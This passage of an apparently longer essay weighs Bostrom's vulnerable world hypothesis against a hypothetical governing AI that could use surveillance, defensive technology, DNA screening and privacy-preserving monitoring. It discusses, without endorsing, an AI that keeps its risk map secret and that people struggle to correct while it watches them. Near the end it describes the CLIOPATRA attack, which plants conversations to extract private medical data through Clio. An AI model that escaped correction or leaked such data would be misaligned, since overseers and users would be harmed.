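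In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom gave up too quickly on avoiding dangerous technologies because he modeled research as drawing balls at random from an urn. Ćirković considers this a poor model, since technologies grow out of one another. He would map the space of possible technologies, find the dangerous branches in advance and leave them alone. He compares this to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to an owner faced with thousands of parts but not to a good mechanic, who knows how the groups of parts fit together and which are likely to fail.

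The analogy is weaker than he suggests, because mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down, and we have no comparable record of civilizations destroyed by their technology. A superintelligence might forecast much better than humans, since it could work out many consequences of known physics and biology before anyone discovered them by accident. If it could reliably predict even the next few decades of technology, it could leave people unmonitored until it foresaw a danger that required monitoring them.

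The map would be extremely dangerous if it leaked. Nielsen recounts that the American bomb designer Ted Taylor told a writer there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb, but would not say what it was. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Nielsen suggests that for some technologies, knowing that a thing is possible may be nearly enough to produce it. So the governing AI would probably have to keep its map secret, and people would have to trust its account of where the dangers were.

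Ćirković finds a fictional version of such an archipelago in Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*. People live in communities of their choice, and "tech locks" hold each one at a chosen level of technology. One community can crossbreed maize but not splice genes. A community that chose a low level could do without most monitoring, which might be an option for Bostrom's religious island. Tech locks wouldn't protect against every black ball, because some might need only materials such as glass and metal, which people can make in a medieval village.

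### Whether the urn holds a black ball

The second premise is the vulnerable world hypothesis itself. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replied to an early version of the paper that he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. The lack of such data is good evidence against claims that the trend is already under way, but much weaker evidence against a sudden discovery. A chart of explosives up to 1940 would not have predicted the atomic bomb, and Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off.

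Another reply is that if a simple recipe for catastrophe existed, chance would have produced it in billions of years. Nielsen objects that nature searches at random and has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while people can use theory to guide their search. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated in magnesium oxide. Fire is unknown there because carbon dioxide normally smothers it. But once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and an intense spark to start a magnesium fire hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and keep itself going on the oxygen released. The fire might spread across the whole planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry. The example shows at most that a civilization can be vulnerable without suspecting it,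 though that is enough for his purpose.

He calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which says roughly that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world remains semi-anarchic. He adds that most technologists assume this without arguing for it. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the ordinary way, because both are about every technology people might ever invent. The danger of a technology also depends on what surrounds it. A fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on the immunity people already have.

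So it's reasonable to be unsure, and Bostrom asks for no more than that. But the hypothesis covers all four of his types, and three of them give the governing AI little reason to watch individuals. The case for universal monitoring should be proportional only to the probability of a Type-1 discovery that meets all the other conditions, such as needing only ingredients found everywhere. That probability must be lower than the probability of the hypothesis, perhaps much lower. Bostrom claims that the case for surveillance and global governance grows with the probability of the hypothesis. This is true of the two together, but it makes the case for surveillance alone look stronger than it is.

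### The people who would use it

Bostrom supports the third premise by going through the milder measures one at a time. Scientists elsewhere will rediscover a secret, governments can't lock up materials as common as glass, threats won't deter the apocalyptic residual, and caution by one laboratory won't restrain the next. He rightly concludes that none of these measures is a general solution, but that leaves open how much they would achieve together. A danger that secrecy can't prevent might still need a rare ingredient that governments could control. Only something like easy nuclear weapons would get past all of the measures at once, so the strength of the premise depends on how likely such a technology is.

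One alternative to monitoring everyone is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization, a group Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual. He estimates that halving this group would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because the number of attackers a new technology would require is unknown and could fall anywhere across several orders of magnitude.

Suppose the number of attackers needed could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. With 8,000 willing attackers, the chance that there are enough is about 98%. With 4,000, it is still about 90%. Lowering the chance to 50% would mean reducing the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 100.

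Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the residual as a fixed group, when events create its members. He names the process after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who would want to end civilization. If so, surveillance that drifted towards totalitarianism would create more of the people it was meant to catch, and governments would respond with more surveillance.

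A novel is weak evidence for this, and Aum Shinrikyo grew up in a democracy. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens the objection, because if halving the number of attackers lowers the risk by only a few percentage points, doubling their number can't raise it by much either. The objection is stronger when attackers have to cooperate. Ćirković thinks that even Type-1 attacks would probably need some minimum number of people working together, and a small rise in recruits could then give a group the specialist it lacked.

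An archipelago design could lower or raise the number of people who want everybody dead. People could leave a society they were born into and hate, which ought to reduce the number who become that angry. But a doomsday sect could have its own island, school and charter, and Kukathas's universal rules would give nobody a reason to look inside. Watching such an island more closely than others would intrude much less than tagging everyone on Earth, though the governing AI would have to decide which religions were dangerous.

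### Whether the policing would be worse

Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of the policing in his fourth premise because he thinks people already know them well. Hanson disagrees and thinks anyone who looks for new advantages of stronger governance in the far future should also look for new disadvantages.

Governments have killed many millions of their own citizens, and a world government with a camera on everyone would face no foreign armies and little chance of a revolt. Its officials could treat dissent as a threat to humanity's safety. They might block any invention that could weaken their hold on power, and develop the weapons they denied to everybody else. Such a government could easily cause more deaths than Bostrom's own threshold of 1.2 billion.

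An aligned governing AI is a good answer to most of this, but it depends on the alignment being right. If people had made a subtle mistake, they would have to notice it, discuss it and organize a correction while being monitored by the system they wanted to correct. Monitoring everyone therefore removes one unlikely catastrophe but makes another much harder to undo. Hanson warns that extreme but unlikely scenarios are a bad basis for policy, just as extreme cases make bad law, because it may be very hard to weigh one against another. The weighing is hardest for the last few rules on a governing AI's list, where both scenarios are too unlikely for anyone to estimate well.

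Nielsen is extremely hesitant to accept anything like the Panopticon and suspects there are other ways out, but he wonders whether people could design surveillance that increased liberty overall. He is surprised that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency have apparently done much less harm to individuals than the East German secret police did, despite knowing far more about people. Most past systems served the regime that ran them and had little outside oversight, so he thinks better designs are largely unexplored. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", by which he means very strong guarantees, not a mathematical proof, and says that working out how to reach it would take extensive further work.

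### Building it beforehand

Bostrom's fifth premise concerns how much time governments would have to respond to a new threat. A biology laboratory might publish a result this week, and a blogger might explain next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would have days, or only hours, to respond, but a system like the Panopticon would take many years to build. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He accepts that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it all on, and suggests reducing the risk by requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system can operate.

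A superintelligence weakens this premise more than any of the others. It could make and distribute sensors far faster than human governments could, so it would have less need to install them in every home beforehand. It could also read research before publication and might see the blogger's trick before the blogger did. Communities might reasonably agree to such review, and to a plan for emergency monitoring, while refusing to wear sensors in the meantime. But distributing sensors would still take some time, and if one person could release a plague within an hour of reading a recipe, sensors that arrived the next day would be useless.

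The harder problem is justifying the monitoring to the public when the governing AI turns it on. If the danger were something like easy nuclear weapons, the AI couldn't explain its reasons without revealing how to build them. A few trusted people from different communities might examine the evidence in secret, though one of them could leak it. Everyone else would learn only that the AI had found something terrible and that they had to wear a monitoring tag from now on, possibly forever.

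## Defence as an alternative to prohibition

An enforcer can deal with a danger by stopping anyone from causing it or by protecting the people it might hurt. Prevention can require intruding into laboratories and, in the worst case, everybody's home, while protection often doesn't. For example, people would have much less reason to wear a monitoring tag if a released plague infected a few hundred people and then died out. How intrusive the universal rules must be therefore depends on how hard a given harm is to cause compared with how hard it is to protect against. Scholars of war call this comparison the offence-defence balance.

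Suppose an island has a laboratory that breeds dangerous strains of influenza. If its neighbours have no protection, the governing AI has to know which strains the laboratory holds, who has access to them and whether any of those people plans to misuse them. But if buildings everywhere filter their air and a vaccine can reach everyone within two weeks, an escaped virus would do limited damage, and the governing AI could make the island pay for it instead of inspecting the laboratory.

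Protection also makes it easier to tolerate communities that refuse to take part. An island that refuses monitoring tags endangers everyone, because someone could prepare a plague there, while one that refuses air filters mostly endangers itself. Its children haven't agreed to that risk, and it might still pass on an infection, but the other islands can keep their own filters running without its cooperation.

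### What moves the balance

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of invasions. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, defence has a three-to-one advantage.

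Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, extend this to other kinds of attack. Their function F(A, D) gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. To measure the balance, they choose a level of success, find the smallest A that achieves it, and divide D by that A. A higher ratio means an easier attack. The chosen level matters a great deal because society can tolerate a few burglaries but not a few plagues that each kill a billion people. Defence against plagues could require far less investment than attack and still not be good enough.

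Some scholars doubt that the offence-defence balance explains much about war. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether there is any meaningful balance of technological, geographical and human factors that substantially affects how likely and how severe wars are. But a governing AI needs to know the balance only for one kind of harm at a time, not for a whole era, and Garfinkel and Dafoe define it that way.

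New technology often shifts the balance between attack and defence by changing the resources each requires. Machine guns and barbed wire made it much harder to take territory, which European powers failed to foresee before the First World War. Speed and warning time matter too, and distance helps mainly by giving defenders more time. Time is especially important against disease. If cases double every three days, an outbreak of 1,000 cases becomes about a million in a month, and finding it ten days sooner means about a tenth as many cases.

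The balance between attack and defence can also change when both sides spend more. A wall across half a border is nearly useless because an attacker can go around it, so doubling its length more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded.

Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple models of this effect. In one, a program has N unknown flaws, and the attacker and defender each find some at random. If each finds x flaws, the attacker can expect to have x(N − x)/N that the defender hasn't found. In another, an attacker chooses where to strike along a border while the defender must spread out evenly. The attacker needs a larger local force to break through, but the number of troops that fit at one point is limited. They also discuss an existing model of missile defence in which each interceptor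 has a fixed chance of destroying its target.

In the table's three cases, the program has ten flaws, the border has ten crossing points, and the attacker needs twice the defender's force at a point to break through. Interceptors work half the time, and every missile that gets past them hits. One unit of investment is enough to find one flaw, fill one crossing point with troops, or buy one missile or interceptor.

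| Units invested by each side | Flaws only the attacker knows | Units of force that break through | Missiles that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the first two models, extra spending helps the attacker at first, because the defence still has gaps to exploit. Later it helps the defender, who eventually covers everything. Missile defence never reaches that point, since interceptors would probably get in one another's way before they closed every gap. If each interceptor works half the time, keeping the expected number of hits below one takes 40 interceptors against 10 missiles and 10,000 against 1,000.

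A governing AI doesn't have to match the attackers' effort. If it finds every flaw in a program, the attackers' effort makes no difference, and it could probably give every community patched software long before any community could find the flaws itself. It would have to keep working, because people keep writing new programs, and patches don't stop anyone from tricking a clerk into giving away a password. But none of this work requires watching potential attackers.

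Defences that are only partly effective may not be worth building. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter attacks and still suffer large wars when deterrence fails. A governing AI would prevent the wars, but it could end up in a similar position if it paid for filters and shelters everywhere, found that they weren't quite good enough, and had to monitor everyone as well.

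Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests which biological defences would work best. A vaccine against one disease is like a guard at one crossing point, and there may be far too many possible pathogens to guard against each one. There are far fewer routes of infection. A filter that removes particles from the air also removes viruses nobody has thought of yet, so it protects even against secret weapons. Air filters don't stop infection through food, water or insect bites, which need other defences.

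### The case for building defences

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, makes a broad case for this approach. The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that people should speed up technologies that protect relative to those that harm, and should choose ones that don't give more power to a central authority. Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, had set out the idea about a year earlier in "My techno-optimism", a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023).

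His example is a pandemic in 2042. Scientists sequence a new virus, and by the next day people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Open-source instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are due within weeks. At first, most people just rely on filtered air. Later, about 60% of them wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months, although simulations had suggested it could be five times worse than Covid.

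The numbers are plausible only if the filters prevent much of the virus's spread. Suppose 60% of infected people stop spreading the virus completely. Each case then causes, on average, 40% as many new cases as before, which ends an outbreak only if each case had been causing fewer than 2.5. If each case would otherwise cause ten more, filters and ventilation would first have to prevent more than three quarters of the spread.

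Buterin prefers defence to central control for several reasons. Central authorities can themselves be a source of danger. He notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, though this is disputed, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Bans are also unstable in a non-totalitarian world because whoever cheats most gets ahead, although he grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far. Defensive research also often has other benefits that justify its cost. For example, studying how viruses persist in the body might help with Long Covid and perhaps with Alzheimer's disease.

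His political argument is the most relevant to an archipelago. When attack is easy, he expects either constant danger or a permanent ruler who poses as everyone's protector. When defence is easy, small free societies can survive, as Switzerland has. He discusses Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of what people propose when they care about safety but not decentralization. His alternative is technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

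An archipelago design with a governing AI does assume this, so it can borrow only part of Buterin's argument. The AI could supply every community with vaccines, but if only it could make them, communities would be just as dependent on it as before. Buterin's reasoning suggests that it should also teach communities to make and check their own. This would take the AI very little effort and leave people with some protection if its alignment turned out to be flawed.

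Communities may also use defences against the people the universal rules protect. Impregnable walls around an island keep invaders out, but they can also imprison anyone who wants to leave. Buterin says he wants defence like Switzerland's rather than feudal lords' castles, but a wall can serve either purpose. Vaccines, filters and patched software raise this problem much less, so a governing AI has good reason to share them freely and be more careful with fortifications.

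Buterin admits that the most compelling criticism of his original essay came from people worried about AI safety. They argued that half a century would be enough time to build good defences, but that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, so somebody also had to slow down the dangerous work. He now supports legal liability, mainly for the users of AI but also for those who deploy or develop it. He also proposes making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe, which would encourage everyone to secure their systems.

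If Vitalik Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, while consumer laptops would need none. This is a fairly limited prohibition, held in reserve, but it means that even a committed supporter of defence doesn't expect defence alone to handle a rival superintelligence.

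### When destruction keeps the advantage

Bostrom's version of the idea, differential technological development, is mostly about the order in which inventions arrive. Even if people will eventually make every possible invention, it is much better for the protective ones to come first. The world is vulnerable from the time a destructive technology arrives until protection becomes reasonably affordable. If a new technique carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each month until there is a defence, the risk over an unprotected year is about 11%. Developing the defence a year sooner, or the technique a year later, removes that risk.

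But some vulnerabilities might never close. Bostrom considers technological maturity, when people have come close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Until then, a civilization with a dangerous weapon can hope that somebody will invent a defence. At maturity, nothing important is left to invent, so any advantage destruction still has over defence will be permanent. He suggests that protective technology against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

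A governing AI makes this reply more pressing. It could shorten the dangerous gaps by developing defences quickly, but it would also bring civilization to maturity sooner, along with any weapon that has no defence. Defences that only delay the danger would then be worth less, because the delay would be shorter.

There would still be lasting defences against many dangers. A program has a finite number of flaws, so a patient enough defender can remove them all. Filters and quickly developed vaccines could probably handle most contagious diseases. They would do much less against mirror bacteria, which could attack crops and wild plants as well as people. Nuclear weapons may always beat defences, but they need materials so scarce that the governing AI can watch a few mines and enrichment plants without monitoring everybody else.

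Shelters give a little protection against nearly every threat. If sealed shelters could hold 1% of the world's people, 80 million would survive a plague that killed everyone outside. Humanity would avoid extinction, but the death toll would still be far above Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Shelters are therefore a good backup for other defences, but their protection is a poor reason to leave a doomsday laboratory alone.

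### What tests of today's systems can show

Current evidence is mostly about whether AI makes attacks easier. In biology, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in February 2026 that tested whether AI help improves novices' laboratory work. They assigned 153 people to work with or without it. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

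These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, too few for a precise estimate. A rough calculation puts the true effect of AI help between about 9 percentage points worse and 6 points better, and a gain of 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Still, it shows that laboratory work was hard for novices even with a capable AI advising them, which is somewhat reassuring about the near future.

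The trial is much weaker evidence about mature technology. Novices fail at laboratory work partly because it takes manual skill, and a machine that did the work for them would remove that obstacle. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps defence. If AI made it twice as easy to produce a virus and ten times as fast to produce a vaccine, people might be safer overall, but a trial of novices would record only the first change.

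AI could change both attack and defence soonest in software. When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019, human testers could still find flaws that automated tools missed, and AI has since become much better at this work. Their model predicts that better tools will help attackers first and defenders later. It also suggests that the attackers' advantage could be small if both sides use similar tools, because defenders would tend to find the same flaws and could patch them.

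Tests of attack alone don't measure how far along this path the world is. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI systems can break into simulated computer networks. A rising score means that attackers have better tools, but it doesn't show how many of the same weaknesses a defender with the same AI would have fixed beforehand. A test of the balance between attack and defence would give both sides the same system, increase their budgets together, and count how often the attacker still got in.

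Even that experiment would measure only today's software. A governing AI could run such experiments constantly and relax or tighten its rules as the results changed. But for harms that could end civilization, it couldn't wait for a defence to fail before learning that the balance between attack and defence had shifted. It would have to rely on simulations, small trials and its understanding of the science.

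### Distance between the stars

Communities could also protect themselves by moving very far apart. The nearest star system is about 4.2 light years away, so no plague would drift there by accident and any invasion would take years. If defenders can see a launch, the warning time in years is d(1/v − 1), where d is the distance in light years and v is the attacker's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, the defenders would have about 38 years to prepare. At 99%, they would have about 15 days, and at 99.99%, less than four hours.

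Distance between star systems is a good defence against slow attacks but a poor one against very fast ones. It would still let a governing AI drop many of its rules. An accident with a virus would harm only the system where it happened, so the settlers there could decide for themselves how much monitoring they wanted.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) argues that some physical catastrophes, such as vacuum decay, would defeat this protection. Empty space might not be in its most stable state. If something pushed a small region into a more stable one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. There would be almost no warning, because the light from its origin would arrive only just before it did. Only galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach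 would be safe.

This would make spreading out across space a source of risk rather than protection. Each newly settled star system would add another group that might trigger the catastrophe, much as each new island adds to the risk on Earth, and one failure anywhere would eventually reach all the others. The danger may not exist, and as with strange matter, Bostrom cites analyses that give today's particle accelerators a negligible chance of causing it. For billions of years, natural cosmic rays have collided at higher energies than any accelerator reaches without destroying the universe. But a much more advanced civilization might create conditions that have never occurred in nature.

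How intrusive a rule against vacuum decay must be would depend on what it takes to cause the decay. If it took a machine the size of a moon, the governing AI could look for such machines from outside and leave the settlers alone. If a small device were enough, the AI would have to watch every workshop in every settled system. It couldn't do this from Earth, because a message to even the nearest settlers and their reply would take more than eight years, so a copy of the AI would have to travel with the first ship.

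## Monitoring that reveals little

No defence is good enough against some dangers, so the governing AI will have to watch for people preparing to cause them. How much of everyone's life it must see depends on how it monitors them. A bomb-sniffing dog can clear a suitcase without anyone learning what is packed in it. The universal rules could stay fairly shallow if a monitor worked the same way, but it would also have to be right nearly every time.

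### How good the monitor has to be

If all 8,000 of Bostrom's undeterrable people, one in a million of the world's population, planned an attack in the same year, a monitor that missed one plotter in 1,000 would miss about 8 of them. Civilization could survive 8 ruined buildings, and probably 8 ruined cities. But if a single successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, the monitor has to be far more reliable.

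| Share of plotters missed | Expected misses among 8,000 | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.008 | 0.8% |

Keeping the expected number of misses under 0.01 takes a miss rate of about one in 800,000.

The monitor will also flag innocent people. If it wrongly flags one person in 10,000 each year, that is 800,000 people, or 100 for each of the 8,000 real plotters. If only 80 of those plotters act in a given year, there are 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Over an 80-year life, about one person in 125 would be wrongly flagged, so most people would know someone who had been.

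Adding a second monitor reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose each monitor misses one plotter in 1,000 and the two fail independently. If an alarm from either starts an investigation, together they will miss only one plotter in a million but raise about 1.6 million false alarms a year. If an investigation requires alarms from both, false alarms nearly vanish, but the pair misses about 16 plotters instead of 8. In practice the failures won't be independent, because a plotter who has found a way to fool one camera will probably fool the next.

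It would be hard to confirm that a monitor was this good. Testers could stage attacks, but even if the monitor caught all of them, they would need about 3 million to be 95% confident that it missed fewer than one in a million. The staged attacks would also have to resemble real ones, which could use methods the testers had not thought of.

### Watching materials instead of people

The easiest way to limit what monitoring reveals about people's lives is to track something that dangerous projects need and ordinary life doesn't. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium qualify, so inspectors can account for these materials and ignore everyone who has none. Large computing clusters are another candidate because they fill buildings and use a lot of electricity. No treaty yet requires international inspection of them, and monitoring them will become less effective if people learn to build dangerous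 AI with less computing power.

Governments are now trying this with synthetic DNA. Laboratories order it from companies, which can compare each order with known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Until recently, American companies ran these checks mostly by choice. Gammack, who heads one such company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier who skips the checks may win the order. That helps explain why the companies want a law. In June 2026, some of their leaders and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for one (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

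On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that goes part of the way, described in the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

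It also covers benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised. This is purely a supporting rule. Nobody objects to the machines themselves, but without the rule a plotter could buy one to avoid placing an order that would be screened.

Under these penalties, a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which may lose federal funding for up to five years. An enforcer that treated the islands of an archipelago this way would need to see much less, since each island would have a reason to police its own laboratories. People would still be watched, but by their neighbours.

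The policy has large gaps. It doesn't bind private laboratories, and a future president can revise it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's coverage, reports criticism from biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States, that it leaves out the many machines already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that somebody could order parts of a dangerous sequence from different suppliers.

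A governing AI could close most of these gaps. It could apply the rule to every community and compare orders across all suppliers, which would catch an order split among several of them. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it works the same way but no longer resembles any known threat. A superintelligence might be able to judge what a sequence would do without checking it against a list. But it would have to know what every laboratory on Earth was making, so the rule would become more intrusive for biologists, while everyone else would notice nothing.

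Today's goals are modest compared with the numbers in the table. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Meeting these goals would be a great improvement, and a plotter who got the DNA would still face difficult laboratory work. But one supplier in ten would still fail the test, and a plotter who knew which suppliers would fail could get the DNA every time.

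Monrad and colleagues therefore also want "strategic ambiguity", in which policies and disclosures leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The same secrecy would make it hard for communities to check whether their enforcer was screening fairly. It would be unnecessary if every supplier screened perfectly.

Screening can also spread without a universal rule. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that requirements for access to the American market may lead foreign companies to screen without a treaty. Islands could likewise refuse to trade in DNA with any island that didn't screen. This would work on islands that wanted the trade, but the island most worth worrying about might not want it.

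None of these controls would stop a bomb made of glass and metal, so the governing AI would still have to watch people to prevent one.

### Answering one question

A superintelligence that must monitor people could still be made to learn very little about them. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency" for arrangements that enforce an agreed standard of who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. Its examples include the sniffer dog and the secret ballot, which reveals the total without revealing how any person voted.

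They trace the usual failures to three problems. Once someone has a copy of some information, the person who shared it can no longer control it. Information also comes in bundles, so a customer who shows a driving licence to prove she is old enough to buy a drink also reveals everything else printed on it. And if a trusted third party checks the whole bundle instead, that party could misuse it, so someone has to oversee them too.

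Trask and colleagues break the solution into five parts, using a letter as their example. The right-hand column applies the same parts to a sensor that detects bombs.

| Part | In a letter | In a bomb monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope hides the contents from the postman | Nobody sees the recording while a program examines it |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out what the reader shouldn't know | An alarm reveals a likely bomb and nothing else about the room |
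| Input verification | The signature | The recording comes from a real sensor in that room |
| Output verification | The wax seal | The agreed program, and no other, produced the answer |
| Flow governance | A safe with a combination lock | No one party can change what the program looks for |

Cryptographers have developed several tools for the first part, including ways to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Trask and colleagues conclude that companies will find it harder to claim that they need a copy of someone's data to provide a service. The same would be true of a governing AI. It could let a small sealed program examine each recording and report only "nothing" or "look closer". The program would report "nothing" for nearly everyone nearly all the time, and the AI itself would learn no more than that.

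The best worked example comes from nuclear disarmament. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle 1,000 warheads. Inspectors want to confirm that the objects entering the dismantling plant are real warheads, but the country can't let them see the design. In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed checking this with a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

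A simplified version, close to the description in *ZKPs* (2020), works like this:

1. The inspectors have one warhead they trust, perhaps because they picked it themselves from a deployed missile. The country presents a second object and claims that it is identical.
2. The country secretly prepares two films, each already exposed with the inverse of the warhead's X-ray image, and seals them in boxes.
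3. The inspectors choose at random which box goes behind which object.
4. Radiation passes through both objects onto the films. If an object matches its film, the light and dark areas cancel, and the film comes out a uniform grey.
5. The inspectors open the boxes. Two grey films mean that the country passes, and the inspectors have seen nothing but grey.

If the second object is a fake, the country can prepare one film to match it. But it doesn't know where the inspectors will put that film, and half the time they will put it behind the real warhead, where it will show a mismatch. The chance that the fake goes undetected is therefore about one in 1,000 after 10 rounds and less than one in a million after 20, so the inspectors can reach the accuracy in the first table without learning the warhead's design.

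Others have taken the idea further. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) presents a system for comparing real objects, and *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a software prototype for tracking warheads. In the prototype, a country makes cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes whose contents it can't change later, then proves facts about the contents without opening the envelopes. The researchers plan to let any sufficiently large subset of a treaty's members take part in verification, which would suit an archipelago.

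But the film test shows only that a declared object is what its owner claims. It can't reveal an undeclared warhead hidden in a cave. A ban on home-made weapons deals entirely with things people don't declare, so such proofs would help much more with arsenals and known laboratories than with home kitchens.

Communities also can't safely read the sealed program if it looks for a secret danger. If the governing AI discovers that anyone can make a bomb from three household items, the program has to look for those items, and reading it would reveal the recipe. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes tools that let small actors audit information they can't access. Such tools might let an island confirm that its sensors run the same program as everyone else's, and that the program can send only two messages. It would be much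 harder to confirm that the program looks only for bombs, because nobody is allowed to know what the bomb looks like.

### Machines that read and people who don't

A system that reads private material and shows people only summaries already exists. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies what people use its Claude AI models for. One model records the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar conversations and discards any group that comes from too few accounts. Another model summarizes each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that contain private information.

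On nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the groups it produced contained private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, analysing one conversation a day from each of 8 billion people would cost about $1.4 billion a year, hundreds of times less than Bostrom's estimate for tagging everyone.

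But Clio protects people by ignoring anything that only a few of them do, while a monitor for catastrophes has to find one person. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that something is absent. When Anthropic uses Clio to find people who break the rules, the company switches off the minimum group size and the final check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Those runs have caught real abuse, including a network of automated accounts producing spam. But the need to switch off these protections suggests that a monitor can't keep Clio's privacy and also find one dangerous person.

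Summaries can be revealing even when they mention no individual. Clio treats details as private if they identify a village of 100 people, and the Clio paper lists harm to whole communities as a remaining risk. This risk is much greater in an archipelago, where a summary of what 5,000 islanders discuss may describe a particular religion.

Privacy protections can also fail against someone who tries to break them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built their own copy of Clio and fed it invented medical conversations along with malicious ones. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. The AI model meant to catch leaks missed major ones.

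Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told Annamalai and colleagues about mitigations it was exploring. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), it let three outside research groups run studies in spring 2026 through the same tool, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers never saw a conversation. Anthropic had Imperial College London audit the privacy of the data, and the auditors couldn't identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues aren't persuaded, because the audit didn't consider an outsider who plants conversations to extract a particular person's secrets. They think only formal guarantees, meaning mathematical limits on what the output can reveal, are enough. But no such guarantee can cover the people reported by a monitor that must report individuals.

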